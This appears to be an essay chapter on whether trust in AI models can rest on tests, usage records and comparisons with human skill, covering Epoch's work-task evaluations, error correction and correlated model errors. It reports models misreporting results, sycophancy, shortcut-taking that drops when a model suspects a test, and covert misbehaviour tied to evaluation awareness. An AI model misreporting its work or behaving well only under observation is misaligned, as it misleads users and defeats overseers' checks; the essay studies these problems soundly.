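Much of what people now ask models to do has no clear test of success. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, examined how models handle this kind of work by giving them tasks from its own. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each tried 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report or planning an experiment. The models got about as much background as a new employee would, one attempt at each task, and no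 help.

People at Epoch then graded the models' work by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

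GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect the mistake, which is why such work is hard to check.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model grade the work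 would not have solved the problem.

These scores come from a few tasks at one organisation, and some of the requirements reflect its taste in charts. In Durán's computational reliabilism, they would count as social assessment and could not establish reliability alone. The scores are also changing quickly. Epoch dropped one simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more freelance projects than earlier ones to a standard a paying client would accept.

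### What records from use add and what they leave out

A laboratory test of the Swedish system could have measured how well it scores mammograms, but not whether radiologists would look less carefully after seeing a low score. The trial's results include any such effect because they are based on what happened to the women. Records from use also cover the actual mix of cases and can reveal when it changes.

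Records of models in use leave out errors that nobody finds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have tumours, and a network flags 90 of those 100 along with 10 healthy people. If only flagged patients have biopsies, the hospital's record shows 90 correct verdicts out of 100 and no missed tumours. The ten missed tumours enter the record only if someone follows up the unflagged patients, as the Swedish researchers did.

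A good record may also be largely due to the people who check the outputs. If a network reads 940 of 1,000 scans correctly and a radiologist corrects 50 of its 60 mistakes, the hospital's reports are right 99 per cent of the time. A manager who mistook this figure for the network's own accuracy and removed the radiologist would raise the number of wrong reports from 10 to 60.

In some fields, people's response to a model's output changes the outcome. If a model warns that a patient is likely to deteriorate and the doctors prevent it, the good warning may appear in the record as a mistake. Storm forecasters don't have this problem, because a forecast doesn't affect the storm it is compared with.

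### Whether trust carries over to work that nobody can check

Models that do well on checkable tasks tend to do better on other tasks too, as one would expect when the tasks require some of the same skills. Reading a table correctly, for example, helps with both answering a test question and writing a research report. Someone choosing between two models for a task with no answer key could reasonably start with their scores on checkable tasks.

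That supports ranking models more than it supports believing them, and even the ranking can be wrong. Two models level on benchmarks came out 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. During training, developers can reward a model millions of times for correct code or valid proofs, because a program can check the answers. On tasks where only slow and disputed opinions are available, the model gets much less of the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought skilled intuition needs. So training has probably worked best on the tasks that are easiest to check, which makes them a biased sample of what a model can do.

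The experiment with withheld cyclones is a similar warning from a field where researchers could check the answer. Skill at forecasting ordinary weather did not carry over to storms stronger than any in training, but skill at forecasting strong storms in one ocean partly carried over to another. Success depended on whether training had included something relevantly similar, and for an open-ended task people often can't tell whether it did.

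Users can still test models on work that looks uncheckable but has a hidden answer. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a new training technique and compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human researchers' improvement. Owen and Bye also warn that models will report better results than this, so a user who relied on these reports would have trusted the models far too much.

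When there is no hidden answer to compare against, a user can often check parts of the work, such as the quotations, calculations and code in a research report. Mistakes in these parts count against the rest of the report more than their correctness counts in its favour, because GPT-6 Astra could have calculated the share of failed runs correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The two sorts of record are easy to confuse when both tools are called AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, for literature reviews and writing among other things. Biologists can draw on decades of blind tests when they judge a predicted protein, but a language model's summary of the literature on that protein has no such record. AlphaFold's success is no reason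 to believe the summary.

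## Where the comparison with human skill fails

Hatcheries trust chick sexers, and hospitals trust scan classifiers, because someone has counted their mistakes. People also trust their own eyes and ears, though hardly anyone has checked how often they are wrong. Whether such ordinary skills can support trust in models depends partly on whether they have advantages that models lack.

### Being right about words and being right about ulcers

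The way a community uses a word partly determines what the word means. If nearly all English speakers came to use "tumour" only for malignant growths, the word would mean a malignant growth. So a child who learns to use words as other people do is partly right just by conforming.

In medicine, a model can match what experts write and still be wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors wrote that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found that a bacterium caused most of them. A language model trained only on medical texts from 1975 would have repeated the doctors' mistake.

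Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes a similar contrast using the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may write it because a calibrated instrument gave that reading, while a language model may produce it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the laboratory's version depends on the sample. Reynolds also reports Ruyant's proposal that language models represent what would be appropriate to write rather than how the world is. If so, an invented reading could be appropriate in a laboratory report and still be false.

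The best reply is that this difference is between kinds of question rather than between people and models. Chick sexers are nearly always right about a chick's sex, which usage doesn't settle. A model that corrects someone's grammar benefits from the link between usage and correctness just as a native speaker does. The difference therefore weakens any argument that moves directly from understanding speech to trusting a model about medicine, but it doesn't affect the comparison with perception.

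What people write about medicine also depends partly on medical facts. Reynolds gives the example of fever. Over time, doctors have adjusted their thermometers, their thresholds and their estimates of normal body temperature, each in light of the others, and their writing reflects those corrections. A model can learn a lot about fever from that writing.

### What training rewards

Natural selection favoured plovers that saw correctly where a fox was, whereas the first stage of a language model's training rewards predicting the next piece of text, whether or not the text is true. If nine in ten passages on some subject repeat a falsehood, the model's loss is lowest when it gives the falsehood a probability of about 90 per cent.

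Developers often go on to reward the answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so models can learn to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. Reynolds points out that a sycophantic model may be tracking raters' approval very accurately.

Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* describes the general problem for science. Researchers have to give a model an objective that matches the ultimate aim of their research, which might be truth, knowledge or understanding. Boge distinguishes mismatches that researchers knowingly accept from those they don't notice.

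AlphaFold is an example of a mismatch that researchers accepted. Its training rewarded accurate shapes but not explanations of how proteins fold, which biologists also want. Boge doesn't find this very worrying, since accurate shapes are worth having. AlphaFold may have learned some of the physics anyway. When Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it single proteins with decoy structures and no related proteins to compare in 2022, its confidence still closely tracked how near each decoy was to the real structure.

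Boge's example of an unnoticed mismatch comes from particle physics. Physicists trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on images of familiar particle jets (sprays of particles from a collision). They hoped that a poorly reconstructed image would indicate unknown physics. Early results looked good, but the "unknown" jets in the usual tests were also more complex than the familiar ones. When Finke and colleagues swapped the two sets in 2021, the autoencoder could no longer detect the anomalies, because it had learned to reconstruct complex images and could reconstruct simpler ones at least as well.

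They traced the failure to the loss, the average squared error over the pixels. If a pixel has a brightness of 1 and the network rebuilds it as 0.5, the squared error is 0.25. If the network completely misses a faint pixel of brightness 0.1, the squared error is only 0.01, so missing 25 of these faint pixels adds the same amount to the loss. Training therefore made the network good at rebuilding bright pixels, which weren't what the physicists wanted to know about.

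Recent evidence suggests that a model can seem right without being right. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. The model appeared so honest that peralice first suspected the grading program was raising false alarms. But the model had misreported the numbers in its own code by amounts that mattered. The tests took only a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative. They don't show that training caused the false reports, though a reward for convincing a grader would encourage such reports.

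Natural selection rewards survival rather than truth, so a bird that flees from ten harmless shadows for every real hawk may outlive a bird with better judgement. Developers can train a scan classifier directly against biopsy results, which ties it to the truth more closely than evolution tied human vision. The difference between human skill and a model's is therefore large when raters judge answers by reading them, and small or even reversed when something independent settles what is correct, though a network can learn a shortcut even then.

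### Whether a new mistake can be caught

Someone who reaches for a cup and misses finds out at once. Reynolds asks when something similar is true of a model, and assesses the model together with any records, tools, sensors and reviewers active for the task, calling the whole set-up an "arrangement".

A model trained on medical writing inherits the effects of past corrections. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. Live answerability requires a way for a new discrepancy to affect the output now. If a regulator withdrew a drug this morning, a model with no access to today's records can't take that into account, however well it was trained.

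Training on text doesn't guarantee that a model is answerable to the facts, even indirectly. A model trained on propaganda is shaped by many revisions, but the propagandists made those revisions to suit an audience or a party line, not to match the facts.

A live route also isn't enough for what Reynolds calls corrective control, which is the ability to detect and repair new errors. That takes five things:

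1. Relevant facts reach the arrangement.
2. The arrangement can register a mismatch between those facts and its output.
3. The check doesn't simply repeat the original error.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. The arrangement can make a change that improves the output in time.

These have to work together. Reynolds imagines a thermometer whose independent monitor correctly warns when the readings drift, but everyone ignores the warnings. Only the last item is missing. A hospital would be in the same position if it filed away biopsy results that contradicted its scan classifier and never told the doctors.

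Adding tools to a language model supplies some of these things and not others. Reynolds's framework leads to predictions like these:

| Addition | Errors it should help with | Errors it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Searching current records | Outdated facts and invented references | Mistakes in the records, and facts that nobody has recorded |
| Running code and reading the results | Bugs that a test exposes | Bugs that the tests don't cover |
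| A camera or other sensor | Wrong descriptions of what is in view | Quantities that need a calibrated measurement |
| Comparing several answers from one model | Slips that vary between attempts | Mistakes that the model makes every time |

Reynolds proposes an experiment to test this approach. A medical model would answer some questions that published guidelines settle and others that require a new measurement from the patient. Access to records should mainly help with the guideline questions, and access to a measuring tool should mainly help with the others. If access to records helped equally with both, that would count against the approach. Nobody has reported running this experiment, and Reynolds accepts that a simpler theory about what information the model has could predict the same result.

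Training a model against a proof checker or tests of its code corrects errors, but that correction stops when the training ends. Reynolds notes that a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't determine whether today's figure is right. A user who corrects a chatbot may improve the rest of that conversation, but unless the system stores the correction, the next user gets the same mistake, whereas a human colleague will usually remember a correction the next day.

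People often lack live correction too. Radiologists seldom hear about the tumours they missed, and nobody can check a history book's account of a medieval battle against the battle itself. But someone who trusts their eyesight about a cup has corrected it thousands of times by reaching for things, and Dr Clark has no such history with the network. This seems to me the most useful of the proposed differences, because we can ask of any particular set-up what would reveal a wrong answer.

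### Tests that a model may recognise

An optician can assume that a patient's eyes work the same way in the clinic as on the road. Patients may guess or memorise the chart, but being examined doesn't sharpen their sight. Testers can't always assume that recent language models behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use. These models can often distinguish the two, and many generate text saying that they may be in a test. At least some behave differently because they detect one.

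Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the best about 89 per cent. For each of the three main developers, the newest model did better than the older ones. The benchmark measures what models can do when asked, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that detecting a test and acting on the detection can vary partly independently.

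There is also some evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In one of peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the slightly older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and introducing such reasoning reduced it.

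To see what this does to a test result, suppose a model takes shortcuts 7 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 34 per cent of the time otherwise. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 80 per cent of tests but only 10 per cent of real uses:

rate in tests = 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% ≈ 12%

rate in use = 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34% ≈ 31%

The test would make the model look more than twice as well behaved as it is. More tests of the same kind would estimate the 12 per cent more precisely, but they would not bring the estimate any closer to 31 per cent. If a model recognises tests, the difference between test cases and real cases matters even when the tasks are otherwise identical.

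Testers could correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested if they knew how much that suspicion changes its behaviour, but they often don't know this. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one audit in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The forum writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report hardly estimates the size or direction of the effect.

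A model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This problem is worst for conduct, such as whether the model takes shortcuts or reports its failures honestly. It is smaller for accuracy, since suspecting a test doesn't give a model an answer it lacks, although the model could try harder or deliberately do badly. The problem hardly arises for a simple scan classifier with fixed weights, which gives the same output for the same image wherever the image comes from.

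People also behave differently when someone is watching. Doctors wash their hands more often when they know an observer is on the ward. A language model's conduct is more like hand-washing in this respect than like eyesight, which stays the same whether or not anyone is watching. Testers can respond much as hospitals do, by checking when nobody expects it. They can verify a random sample of real outputs, chosen after the model has produced them, so that nothing distinguished the sampled cases from the rest when the model was working on them.

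Such a sample can't show what a model would do in a rare emergency that hasn't happened yet. Testers need realistic simulations for that, and they can partly measure the realism. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model says it suspects a test in safety tests and in real traffic, and finds similar rates for most of the tests. It also warns that a model may recognize a test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers under test arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do.

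### Many users and few independent opinions

If one doctor tends to misread a certain kind of scan, the mistake affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague may well notice it. A network used by a hundred hospitals makes the same mistake in all of them, so a second opinion from another of those hospitals won't reveal it.

Checking one model's answer against another's helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Part of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different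 companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used a standard formula, in which k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

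Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ 4.128). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, measured against the majority view of 100 people. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Using simulated panels, Kohli roughly estimated that a panel of ten people is equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

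Large groups of models can all fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All of the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to any of those problems. That rate is more than twice what a standard statistical model predicts from how often pairs of models fail together, though the true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems.

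Choosing models from different companies is the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it has little effect on how often two models accept the same false claim. They use an exact formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

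In one set of measurements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, this drop reduces the share they both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent, according to the formula. Cutting each model's error rate to 15 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce that share to 6.8 per cent. In practice, the share for pairs from different families was 8.9 per cent, higher than the formula suggests, because their error rates differed too.

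Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They separately presented two models with opposite claims, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, this method cannot distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

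Choosing models that differ more can make their majority vote somewhat more reliable. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how much structure models' answers to open-ended questions share by measuring how well pairs of answers compress together. Groups of five models chosen to share less structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

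Human experts share errors too, as doctors once did about ulcers. One network used in a hundred hospitals also has an advantage over a hundred doctors, because once someone finds a fault, the developers can correct it everywhere at once. But people are less likely to find the fault if every second opinion comes from a similar model.

### The charge of a double standard

Some philosophers think critics exaggerate the contrast between people and models. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often demand more openness from algorithms than from one another. People accept a judge's explanation in terms of beliefs and aims without asking what happened in the judge's brain, although the explanation may leave out influences the judge didn't notice. Zerilli and colleagues thought it would be unfair to require a deeper kind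 of explanation from an algorithm.

Cameron Buckner has warned against the related mistake of comparing models with an idealised human. He calls it "anthropofabulation" and first described it in debates about animal minds. For example, a critic who faults a network for describing its own workings falsely should first look at how well people describe theirs.

Experiments on shoppers' explanations and radiologists' repeated ratings support the view that human judgment is also opaque and inconsistent. If opacity or inconsistency ruled out justified trust, people wouldn't be justified in trusting one another either.

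But the charge applies only to demands for reasons. It doesn't apply to the points that nine models provide about two votes' worth of information and that a test can understate how often a model takes shortcuts, because those are comparisons of performance. It is also fair to ask for more testing of a new model than of a new radiologist, because hospitals have long experience of how radiologists go wrong. They know, for instance, that a trained doctor won't mistake violet ink for a sign of cancer. They have to find such things out about a new model, though this gap in evidence shrinks as they learn more about it.

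### Seven claimed divergences

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think the contrast runs much deeper. They describe a language model as taking a random walk through likely next words, with nothing in the process that distinguishes true continuations from false ones. They list seven differences from human judgement:

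| Difference | What they claim about language models | How well the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | They start from text alone | Only for text-only models |
| Parsing | They cut text into fragments instead of taking in a situation | True of how text enters the model, but not a description of what later layers do |
| Experience | They have word associations but no remembered events or sense of how objects behave | Strongest for text-only models that store nothing between conversations |
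| Motivation | They have no aims of their own | Disputed, but reliability doesn't require aims |
| Causality | They rely on surface correlations | Too strong as a general claim |
| Metacognition | They can't monitor uncertainty and must always answer | False of current models |
| Value | Nothing is at stake for them, and they aren't accountable | True about accountability |

The claim about grounding is the clearest example of a claim that holds only for text-only models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that models with cameras or microphones still don't explore the world with a body. That is true of most of them, but a radiologist reading a mammogram doesn't explore anything either. The radiologist and a network reading the same mammogram both respond to an image that the patient's body produced.

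The claim about metacognition no longer holds, since some models now decline most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong. As for causality, Reynolds discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed. Reynolds cautions that the moves in Othello fully determine the board, whereas text leaves out much of what matters about a patient. So the experiment shows that a model can learn more than surface patterns, but it doesn't show how much current models have learned about the causes of disease.

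Describing a model as a random walk doesn't support the broader conclusion either. Any process that produces words one at a time, including a person talking, has some probability of producing each next word. The description doesn't specify what determines those probabilities, which might include an internal record of a board or a correctly computed sum.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also worry about "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having done the work of judging it. They think this is harmful even when the answers are accurate. But the passenger who takes the station staff's word hasn't done that work either. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take the opposite, reliabilist view that a system's outputs can be justified even if it doesn't understand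 truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. That seems the better view for an individual user. The worry is stronger for a whole profession, because if no doctor practises reading scans, nobody will be able to tell when the network starts to fail.

### Differences of principle and differences that people can reduce

Engineers can't make conforming to medical writing the same thing as being right about medicine. Because the difference is between medical writing and medicine itself, it affects a doctor who only repeats textbooks as much as a model trained on them. Engineering alone also can't make a network accountable for its mistakes, though a hospital can hold a doctor or a company accountable for them.

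The other differences are matters of degree. Where an independent check exists, developers can train against it and hospitals can keep using it afterwards, which solves many of the problems with training targets and correction. Random checks of real outputs can reduce the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. Where no check exists, as with much advice and open-ended research, a better model may still give better answers, but users will find it hard to establish that it does.

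Shared error is harder to remove. Developers can make two models less alike by using different data and methods, but if both learn from the same mistaken textbooks, they may still make the same mistakes. For Dr Baker, a biopsy is better evidence than agreement among several more networks, because its result doesn't depend on what any of them learned.
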